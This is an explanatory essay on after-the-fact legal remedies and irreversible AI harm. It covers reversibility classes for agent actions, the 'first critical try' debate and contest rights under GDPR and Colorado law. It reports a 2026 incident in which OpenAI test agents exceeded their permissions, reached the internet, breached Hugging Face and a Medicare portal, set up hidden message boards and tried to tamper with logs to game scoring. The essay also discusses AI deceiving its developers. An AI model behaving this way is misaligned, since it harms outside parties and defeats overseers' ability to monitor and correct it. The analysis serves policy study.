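# Irreversible AI catastrophes and legal remedies that come after the harm

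## Remedies that follow harm, and what makes a harm irreversible

A legal remedy is a way for a court or another public authority to enforce a right or respond to a wrong. Most remedies are after-the-fact ("ex post"), meaning that they start once a decision or a harm has occurred. For example, a bank refuses a loan or a machine injures a worker, and then somebody complains, appeals or sues. An advance ("ex ante") duty is an obligation that someone must meet before an activity may start or continue, whether or not harm has occurred, such as the duty to pass a driving test.

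Some writers on AI governance claim that after-the-fact remedies would fail against the worst AI failures, because nobody could then review, correct or pay for what had happened. They have in mind catastrophic harm, meaning mass death, the collapse of institutions, or losses far beyond any firm's assets, though statutes set their own thresholds. One route to such harm is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and humans cannot regain control. The claim mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Assessing it requires looking at what each remedy does and at what "irreversible" means, since people use the word for several different things.

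### Five remedies and when they act

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because it has confused her with a bankrupt person of the same name. A contest right lets her challenge the automated decision and have a human review it. The right applies after the decision, often while its effects continue, so the reviewer can still approve the loan. It helps only if she knows about the decision, someone has the authority to change it, and the change comes in time to be useful.

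An appeal takes a formal decision to a higher body, usually a court or tribunal, which can uphold it, overturn it or send it back. An appeal is only possible once there is a formal decision, and the losing side normally has a deadline. Some appeal bodies can suspend a decision while they consider it, for example to prevent a house from being demolished before they rule.

In a damages claim, a person who has suffered a loss sues whoever caused it for payment. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. Courts in some countries add punitive damages on top of compensation to punish or deter. The claim starts after the harm and may end years later, but the prospect of one can affect a company's behavior much earlier, because a company that expects to pay for accidents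 has a reason to prevent them. That reason is weaker if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages a court would award.

A fine goes to the state, not to the victim. A regulator or court can impose one for breaking a rule even if nobody was hurt. For example, a company can be fined for skipping a compulsory safety test on a product that turned out to be harmless. A fine always follows a breach but may come well before any injury, so it is a natural way to enforce duties that apply before any harm occurs.

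An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a court can issue one before harm occurs. Boudreaux (2025) distinguishes injunctions in American law by their timing. Courts have traditionally granted a permanent injunction when the plaintiff showed an injury that money could not repair. When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is still running, a court considers, among other things, whether the plaintiff would suffer irreparable harm before the final judgment. *Irreparable Benefits* (2007), an essay in the Yale Law Journal's forum, explains irreparable harm as the lasting loss that one side would bear if the court ruled wrongly on the preliminary injunction. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, observes that some harms seem to count as irreparable because they are irreversible.

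Undoing harm, compensating for it and deterring it are separate functions of legal remedies. A successful contest or appeal undoes a decision. Damages compensate for a loss without reversing it. Deterrence works on people who have not yet done any harm, and it depends on their believing that a court or regulator will still exist afterwards to make them pay. Near misses, which are incidents with limited harm that could easily have been catastrophic, are of interest because there is still a court afterwards and someone to sue.

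### Undoing, paying, size and spread

The bank can reverse its refusal of the loan, but the woman does not get back the weeks she spent without the money, and if another buyer took the house she wanted, she may not get that either. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any act is irreversible under a narrow enough description, because time runs one way. One workable reading he gives is that an effect is irreversible when restoring the earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult "on a relevant timescale". He sees a continuum between easy and impossible restoration, and the useful question is what restoration would cost. Irreversible harm in the strict sense lies at the far end, where nobody can restore the earlier state at any price, or within any useful time.

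Death is irreversible, yet courts set a sum for it and the money goes to the family. A harm can therefore be irreversible and still compensable in law, although the payment never reaches the person who died. The money may not match the loss. Sunstein argues that people who lose a species or a friendship do not regard what they lost as interchangeable with any sum of money. He also notes that people do name prices for irreversible losses, or at least for the risk of them. A permanent loss is not necessarily a serious one, and his example is a wisdom tooth, which is gone for good once a dentist pulls it but which nobody thinks deserves special legal protection.

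A harm can be too large for a developer to compensate even when money could repair it. If a fault in one widely used AI model stopped payments at every firm in an industry for a month, damages could compensate any one firm for its loss, but the total might exceed everything the developer owns. If no award or insurance policy could in practice cover that total, the risk is uninsurable, though a rich enough payer, perhaps a state, could in principle compensate everyone. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) also separates size from permanence. It proposes one precautionary principle for irreversible harms, under which regulators pay to keep their options open, and another for catastrophic harms, under which they take special precautions against the worst case.

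Harm can also spread beyond the people who can sue. Suppose thieves copy a model that could help someone build a weapon and post its weights, the numerical parameters that make it run, on the internet. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations policy report on models that anyone may download, argues that nobody can contain a model after release and that other people can train it further until its built-in safeguards no longer hold. The same argument applies to stolen models. Deleting the developer's own copy would not remove the others. A person whom a criminal injures with the model's help two years later, in another country, may never learn that a model was involved, let alone whose. The injury might be small and easy to value in money, but there would be no claimant who could trace the loss to a defendant.

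The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats these properties separately. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the factors developers weigh when listing possible systemic risks include a risk's social or economic impact, its spread across the value chain, its speed relative to any countermeasure, and the difficulty of reversing the damage.

### Degrees of reversibility

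AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software tools, offer researchers small cases for observing whether an earlier state can be restored. In *Can You Undo It?*, a November 2026 preprint, Waghmare and Sufi sort an agent's tool calls into five classes. In their scheme, exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the party on whose authority the agent acts can already write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The table lists the classes, the policy Waghmare and Sufi suggest for each, and an example from the tools they tested.

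| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing; the call changes no outside state | Act freely | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Saving a version in Git, a program that tracks changes to files |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table |
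| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time | Clearing the changes queued for the next saved version in Git |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices, as after a disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act without a person's authorization | Overwriting database rows |

"Compensable" has a narrower meaning here than in law, where a court can award money for a death without claiming that the money produces an equivalent state. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the side that acts is also the one that accepts any remaining difference, whereas in a lawsuit the injured person gets a say and a judge decides.

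Their classifier assigns a class to each tool call before it runs. It looks up the tool in a registry of 536 tools, starts from the class of the tool's broadest effect, and then applies ordered rules to the details of the call. The first rule that fits determines the class. A tool missing from the registry gets R4 unless a trusted source has supplied hints about what it does. A separate gate pauses calls in classes R2 to R4 for a person's approval and leaves the rest to existing permissions. The classifier does not make backups or run undo commands. An operator can use a backup to lower a call's class only if the system confirms the backup before the call, and no backup lowers the class of a disclosure.

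Of the 203 tools in the registry that change anything, 115 are labeled R4 and only 31 are labeled R1, or "restorable". These labels are drafts, and the check on them was weak. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 148, with an AI system proposing most of his ratings, and 75 of them matched the registry. Where they differed, he nearly always rated the call as harder to reverse, and he kept only one of the 31 R1 tools in that class. A single reviewer working from AI suggestions cannot establish which labels are right, but the disagreement is roughly what one would expect from Sunstein's point about description. Sufi and his coauthor attribute part of it to differing assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could repair it.

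Their experiments also showed that restoring an earlier state can destroy legitimate later work. An agent edited a file, another writer made a legitimate change to the same file, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. In all eight such cases, this brought back the starting text but erased the other writer's work. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to sort out. The longer other people build on a mistaken state, the less a return to the starting point counts as a repair.

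Checking in advance has drawbacks too, because it can interrupt harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs through a version of the gate that also tracks what the agent has already read. It would have interrupted them 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a pause. It would also have paused the harmful action in all 29 attack runs where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that stops only calls that write something. That entire gain depends on treating web browsing as a way for data to leak, and nobody tested the gate on live agents.

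Reversibility also does not measure severity. The paper warns that a compensable action can do serious harm, or use up time that people do not have, before any compensation arrives. An agent that mistakenly cancels a pharmacy order can place it again the next morning at a known cost, which looks like R2, but the new order does not help a patient who needed the medicine overnight.

### When repair is out of reach

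*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, April 2026) studies how agents can repair damage already done. Each of its 50 tasks, set on a Linux desktop, begins after an agent has caused harm, for instance by exposing personal data or running malicious code. The agent then has 15 or 50 steps to repair it. In the best method, a language model drafted ten recovery plans and a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons chose among them. Human judges preferred the resulting recoveries to those of the plain agent an estimated 67% of the time, but this does not show how much of the damage the agent reversed. People also disagreed considerably about what makes a good recovery plan, and agreement was low when two annotators rated the same pair of plans (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

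Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that some harm is irreversible or takes resources the agent does not have, so the agent can at most mitigate it. They do not count how often this happens. Under their scoring instructions for an automated judge, an agent that cannot undo the harm does well if it documents the extent of the damage, tells the user plainly, takes steps to prevent a recurrence and secures what is left. One of their examples of a highly effective response concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the owner pays. The agent records the damage, preserves the logs and sets up checks on future backups, but the files stay locked.

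In another of their tasks, an agent posts a file of sensitive employee data in a company-wide chat channel. A good recovery deletes the message, checks who still has access and shares the file again in the right place. The system is then safe, but anyone who opened the file in the meantime still knows what was in it. For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4 even when the sender can delete the message.

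Every response that Li and colleagues reward needs a user who can read the report and a system worth securing. Similarly, a damages claim needs a claimant, a solvent defendant and a working court. A large enough failure could remove several of these at once and cause losses that nobody could pay for or repair. Which remedies still work when the harm is both catastrophic and irreversible?

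## The argument that some AI failures leave no chance for review

The claim that after-the-fact remedies would not work for the worst AI failures is a legal version of an older argument that some disasters leave no chance to learn from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that argument in 2002 about dangers including nuclear war, engineered viruses and badly programmed machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later made it central to his case against building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking.

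The argument has four premises:

1. An AI failure could destroy the people, the institutions or the control on which review depends.
2. People can correct a mistake only if somebody comes through it with the knowledge and the power to act.
3. Failures that people survive will not teach them enough to prevent the one they do not survive.
4. Even when a survivable failure carries a usable warning, people may notice it too late or fail to act on it.

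Together, these premises imply that precautions against the worst failure have to work before it first happens. Anyone who accepts only the first two must still accept that nobody could appeal or sue after such a failure. They could still hope that lawsuits and investigations over smaller failures would make the large one unlikely, and most of the disagreement is about whether they would.

### Why trial and error would not work

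In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, which is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable disaster or cope with it, while a terminal one kills its victims or cripples their lives for good. A car theft is personal and endurable, a death is personal and terminal, and genocide is terminal for a whole people. Bostrom calls a risk existential when it is both global and terminal, so that a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

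The law can respond to killing on a scale smaller than extinction. After a murder, the victim's relatives can sue and the state can prosecute. Courts have convicted people of genocide on the evidence of survivors. In each case, someone outside the harm, or who survived it, can still act. A disaster that killed everyone would leave no such person, so the premise that correction needs a survivor is close to a truism in that case.

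Bostrom (2012) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that people learned to manage dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, and that even the worst of these disasters did not settle the long-term fate of the species. He calls this reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn, "unworkable" for existential risks. People would have to get their precautions sufficiently right the first time, which he calls a tall order. Bostrom did the most to popularize this argument, but he does not think it justifies every precaution. He warns that few institutions can get precautions right the first time and that clumsy attempts could backfire. Politicians could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and the total risk could go up.

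It is harder to establish whether an AI failure could do this much damage, because there is no record of past cases to count. Bostrom reports that people who had examined the question typically put existential risk from all sources this century at 10 to 20%, and says these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. He also gives a reason not to trust very small estimates. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their calculation contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that the disaster follows if it does, then the possible mistake alone adds ten chances in a million, ten times the risk they calculated. But this reasoning works for almost any predicted disaster, since one can always suppose that the reassuring analysis is flawed. It is a good reason to recheck the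 analysis, but it does not show that the danger is real.

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form for AI in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He writes that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means, roughly, that a system pursues the goals its makers intend, and the critical try is the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is unaligned. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and expects that with unlimited attempts people would work out in a hundred years or so which ideas succeed. But he thinks they will have only one attempt, and little time to prepare for it because he expects five other developers to be able to build such a system about two years after the leader can. If that is right, restraint by one company, or by one country's courts, would only delay the building of such a system.

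### Four ways to lose the chance of review

"No chance for review" covers several situations, and they leave courts in very different positions.

| What happens | What remains | What a court could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | Nothing | Nothing |
| Courts stop functioning | People with claims, and perhaps evidence | Nothing until somebody rebuilds a court |
| Humans cannot regain control of an AI system | People, courts and perhaps the developer | Find fault and award money, but not get the system stopped |
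| Nobody can recall something released, such as model weights or a pathogen | All institutions, at least at first | Punish the release and compensate victims it can identify, but not end the danger |

Of these outcomes, only extinction by definition rules out review completely and forever. If courts stop functioning, the loss may be temporary. Bostrom notes that one might expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilization, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why people would not recover. A lawsuit ten years later is better than none, although by then the evidence, the developer and its money may all be gone. Courts might also keep operating but be unable to rule against whoever holds power. One of Bostrom's scenarios of permanent stagnation is a stable worldwide regime that blocks change, and he notes that surveillance could make such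 a regime impossible to overthrow.

If humans cannot regain control of an AI system, a judge might still find the developer negligent and order it to switch the system off. Even a developer that wanted to obey could not do so if the system was running on machines that the developer could not reach or identify. The case is unusual for lawyers because the order would fail despite a working court and a willing defendant.

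The irrecoverable release is the most familiar of the four. It can involve knowledge as well as copied model weights. Bostrom's example is a group of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all the mice it infected. They soon published the research openly, and after that no authority could have withdrawn it. Such a release need not be catastrophic, and its harm may be spread over years, leaving plenty of time for hearings about the early victims. It supports the argument only because the danger continues during the hearings.

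*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky 2026), an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), uses the Viking 1 Mars lander to show how a repair mechanism can itself fail. NASA designed the lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and because all later updates had to come through that antenna, NASA lost the lander for good. Courts and regulators are a somewhat similar channel for correcting AI developers' mistakes, and an AI failure that disabled them would also disable the means of fixing it. This is a reason to ask whether a given failure would disable the institutions meant to respond to it, though most imaginable failures would not.

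### How much smaller failures can teach

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, whose failures will not kill anyone, but he argues that these lessons may not carry over. Developers have to train a system while it is harmless and then rely on the result under conditions where it is not. Some problems may not appear until a system is capable enough to cause them. For instance, a system might behave well in order to deceive its programmers. He reasons that if deception appears at a typical point in the order of alignment problems, about half of them would appear only after it, though he acknowledges that its place in the order is a guess. A problem that developers patch in a weak system may also come back in a stronger one.

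Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky writes that for this to be enough, they would have to forecast all the dangerous problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arrive.

His 2026 essay argues the same point by analogy. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that leaked fuel vapors had built up during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers understood the physics and chemistry thoroughly, had experience with earlier probes and could test parts on the ground, but no ground test reproduced eleven months of spaceflight. He also compares the problem to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, which fails because a dishonest person has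 every reason to return the ten.

Several AI safety researchers agree with Yudkowsky that there is a first critical try but disagree with him about what follows. A commenter on his 2026 essay linked to passages by Paul Christiano, Sam Marks, Joe Carlsmith and Buck Shlegeris as examples of the position it opposes, and another commenter summarized their shared view. If a kind of misalignment emerges early, researchers can study it while it is still harmless. If it emerges late, they can use earlier AI systems to do much of the safety work, or perhaps hand the work over to them. Either way, what matters is how much of the early evidence transfers, and the second commenter found nothing in Yudkowsky's essay that could settle this, which seems right. The Mars Observer shows that careful testing can miss a fatal fault, but not how often this happens, and NASA's record is mixed. Viking 1 landed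 and worked for six years before the bad update. Yudkowsky answers that engineers succeed at such projects because they attempt only what they already understand very well, and that nobody understands what happens inside current AI systems nearly so well.

Another complaint is that no evidence could count against the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out their case. They are not neutral, since they were replying to critics who say their own work will destroy the world, but the complaint has force. If good behavior by today's systems is no evidence about tomorrow's, nothing observable today could reassure a believer. Yudkowsky, for his part, describes a gap between Before, when people can observe their failures and learn from them,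 and After, when failure kills the observer. In a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he insisted that gradual progress from Before to After does not remove the need to generalize across the gap.

Researchers cannot test the last step of that generalization in advance, but they can test earlier ones. They can check whether safety training that works on one generation of models still works on the next, and whether forecasts of new kinds of misbehavior come true. A long run of accurate forecasts would be evidence against Yudkowsky's position, though he could still say that the final step is larger than the rest.

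Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, reject the idea of a single critical attempt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the adoption of AI by firms and public bodies, which they expect to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital or a power company has to test a system, reorganize its work and satisfy its regulators before giving the system any real authority. On this view, AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, and people can investigate and correct the failures at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because this would create single points of failure.

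If they are right, after-the-fact remedies have many harms to address and usually enough time to address them. But slow adoption protects a hospital only from AI that the hospital itself chooses to install, not from a system that someone else runs. In the main incident of 2026, described below, the model most responsible had no customers.

### Losses without an event

Some writers who worry about AI catastrophe doubt that it would come as a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is a sudden takeover of the sort Yudkowsky describes. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken a society's institutions until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

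In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process that requires no hostile or deceptive AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to insist. Change in one area speeds up change in others. Humans could permanently lose all effective influence without anyone having decided on it.

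This path offers thousands of occasions for review, but the law would still struggle with it. A benefits office might replace its caseworkers with software, one team at a time. Any claimant can contest her own decision, and she may win if the software made a mistake. But the decisions may all be correct, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that in twenty years nobody in the office will be able to run it any other way. No claimant has suffered that loss individually, no defendant caused it alone, and no date marks when it happened. On their account, then, people would have many attempts rather than one, and after-the-fact remedies would fail because no event would trigger them.

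The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributors from many countries, takes no position on how likely loss of control is. Its February 2026 edition says that current systems show early signs of some relevant capabilities, but not at the level that loss of control would require. It reports that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, others consider them likely, and a third group thinks the chance is modest but the stakes are high enough to demand attention. They disagree partly about how capable AI will become and partly about whether early failures will give enough warning. Some evidence about warnings emerged in the summer of 2026.

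### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In June, OpenAI agents had also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Most of the dates below for the Hugging Face case come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

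| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw some of this |
| June 18 | Agents gain access to the Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI became aware in August |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
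| July 4–5 | Agent activity puts an internal service out of action | OpenAI opened a security incident and took the service offline |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents regain internet access | OpenAI uncovered this only after July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face caught the intrusion but could not tell whose model was behind it |
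| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, though not the source |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own machines | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |
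| September 10 | OpenAI tells the Australian government about the Medicare portal | The government |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, gained access to credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorized message board. According to METR's own report, about 700 agents joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI says that the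 incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The incident was not a catastrophe, and none of the four ways to lose review occurred. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI shut down the tests and quarantined the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage, a measure that works only while the developer holds every copy. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. The incident therefore does not confirm that an AI failure could end review. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and says that today's capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. That is a judgment about the future from the company that knows the models best but also has reasons to present the incident as a lesson learned.

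The dates are better evidence of whether people notice warnings in time. OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They received an alert about the test itself two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. According to OpenAI, the people who handled the service failure in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. The alert that finally led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion came six days after the intrusion ended, and it concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have prompted a faster response.

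These failures had little to do with a lack of knowledge. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company later found that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This supports researchers who think small failures can teach a great deal, since the fix was available and OpenAI has since extended it. Staff are now expected to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

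The events of early July fit Yudkowsky's expectations better. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the message board, and restarted the tests. Within about a day, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the first board existed. The patch suppressed the behavior briefly before it returned in another form, though in this case people survived to apply a better patch.

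It is also unclear how much anyone would have found out without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and still did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saying he strongly believes there was no malicious intent. A court can weigh a statement like that when a developer has identified itself. If the model were stolen, or one that anybody can download, there might be no developer's logs to compare with the victim's.

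The independent investigation also had limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their report. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that, apart from exceptions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a law to give neutral investigators access after any sufficiently severe incident, on the model of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already made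 a milder request, that companies log such incidents systematically and ideally let independent researchers examine the most serious. Reviewers who arrive afterwards depend on logs, and Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with them to get cheated answers past the test's scoring system.

Axios reports that two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April. So at Anthropic, too, months could pass before the public learned what had happened in a test.

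The Medicare case also came to light slowly. OpenAI notified the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the agents accessed the portal on June 18, and had known about the access for part of that time. Australia's courts were open throughout, but people who do not know that a system has accessed their records cannot contest what it did there or ask a court for a remedy.

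## How contest and appeal rights work, and why they need a harm that can be undone

One ordinary case, followed from start to finish, brings out what a successful contest depends on.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a man in Germany loses his job, and a private insurance policy pays him 900 euros a month until he finds work. Because a clerk mistyped a tax number, the insurer's software links his file to another man's payroll record and stops the payments without any employee looking at the case.

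Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. The insurer relies on the contract exception, so Article 22(3) requires it to allow the man to obtain human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to cover a credit score on which a lender relies heavily. Even on that reading, there must be a score, a refusal or some other result about an identifiable person.

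He also has to find out about the decision. The GDPR requires the insurer to disclose that it makes some decisions automatically, but Article 22 does not require it to explain each one. He notices because the money is missing, but a job applicant whose résumé the software never shows to a recruiter might not notice anything.

On March 15 he writes to the insurer. Article 12(3) obliges the insurer to report what it has done about his request "without undue delay and in any event within one month of receipt". The insurer may extend this by two months if the requests are complex or numerous, so an answer on June 15 can be lawful. In the meantime, Article 22 does not require the insurer to resume the payments he needs for rent. Article 18 lets him demand that the insurer stop using the disputed payroll record while it checks the record's accuracy, but it does not require the insurer to resume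 the payments either.

An employee then reviews the case. She needs the power to reverse the decision and records that show the mistake. She spots the wrong tax number, corrects the file, restarts the payments and sends him 3,600 euros for the four months he missed. If she refused, he could complain to a data protection authority, and he could go to court if the authority gave him no update for three months.

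The repair works because money is easy to restore. But if his landlord evicted him in May, the back-payment does not get him the apartment back. The employee can reverse only what the insurer did, and the insurer never controlled the apartment.

### How the laws differ

Legislatures have written this procedure in different ways, and several have changed it recently.

| Law | When the person learns of the decision | What the person can obtain | Deadline for the company | Status |
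|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 12 and 22 | General disclosure when the company collects the data | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, a contest | One month to answer, plus up to two more | In force since 2018 |
| UK: Article 22C of the UK GDPR, added by the 2025 Act | No fixed moment | Information, representations, human intervention, a contest | None in the article; ministers may set one | In force since February 5, 2026 |
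| Quebec: section 12.1 of the private-sector privacy act, added by Law 25 | No later than the decision itself | Reasons, correction, a chance to make observations to an employee able to review the decision | None for the review; 30 days for a correction request | In force since September 2023 |
| Colorado: 2024 AI Act | Before the decision, and again if it goes against them | Reasons, correction, an appeal with human review if technically feasible | None for the appeal | Replaced before it took effect |
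| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | Before the decision, and within 30 days after an adverse one | Correction and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" | None in the statute for the review | Covers decisions from January 1, 2027 |

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its March 2026 *Assessment of the first draft* that a draft compromise among the member states seemed to drop that change. The United Kingdom has gone further. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), Erskine-Fox describes its reform as a move from a prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, and notes that it does not apply retroactively.

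Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets police and other law enforcement bodies withhold the four safeguards, for instance to avoid compromising an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. The affected person may know nothing about it, so review can happen without the usual complaint, provided that some other rule triggers it.

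Colorado's legislature postponed its 2024 Act from February to June 2026, as Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado's AI Act* (2025) reports, and replaced it that May, before it took effect. The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines human review in more detail than the European texts do. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output. A company owes this review only where it is commercially reasonable. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), rules the state adopted on November 19 make this depend on factors such as the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence.

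Consumers cannot sue under the Colorado law, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects to the lack of a right to sue and to the many exempt industries. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law, and that a court order blocks the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the judge rules on a motion that xAI may still file.

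### When waiting is the danger

Under the 2024 Colorado Act, a company did not have to offer an appeal if this was not in the consumer's best interest, including where "any delay might pose a risk to the life or safety of such consumer" (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). For example, if a hospital's software assigns a patient to one emergency treatment and refuses another, an appeal that delayed both could kill her. The drafters evidently assumed that an appeal takes time, so they did not require one when delay could be dangerous. They did not provide a faster review instead, although the Act separately required many companies to assess the risk of discrimination in their systems. The 2026 law does not repeat the exception, but its main duties also do not apply to most healthcare providers.

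American courts have long allowed officials to act first and hear objections later when waiting is dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let the city seize and destroy poultry that inspectors thought was rotten without first giving the owner a hearing. If the inspectors were wrong, the owner could sue for the poultry's value, but a family that ate bad meat during a hearing would have had no comparable remedy. Whether review should come before or after an act therefore depends on whether the harm from acting wrongly or the harm from waiting can be undone, not on urgency alone.

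### Review before an irreversible act

Colorado's Department of Law says the new Act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). A resident whose county uses software to cut her benefits would therefore have to rely on older law, including the constitutional right to due process, which limits how American governments may take something away from a person.

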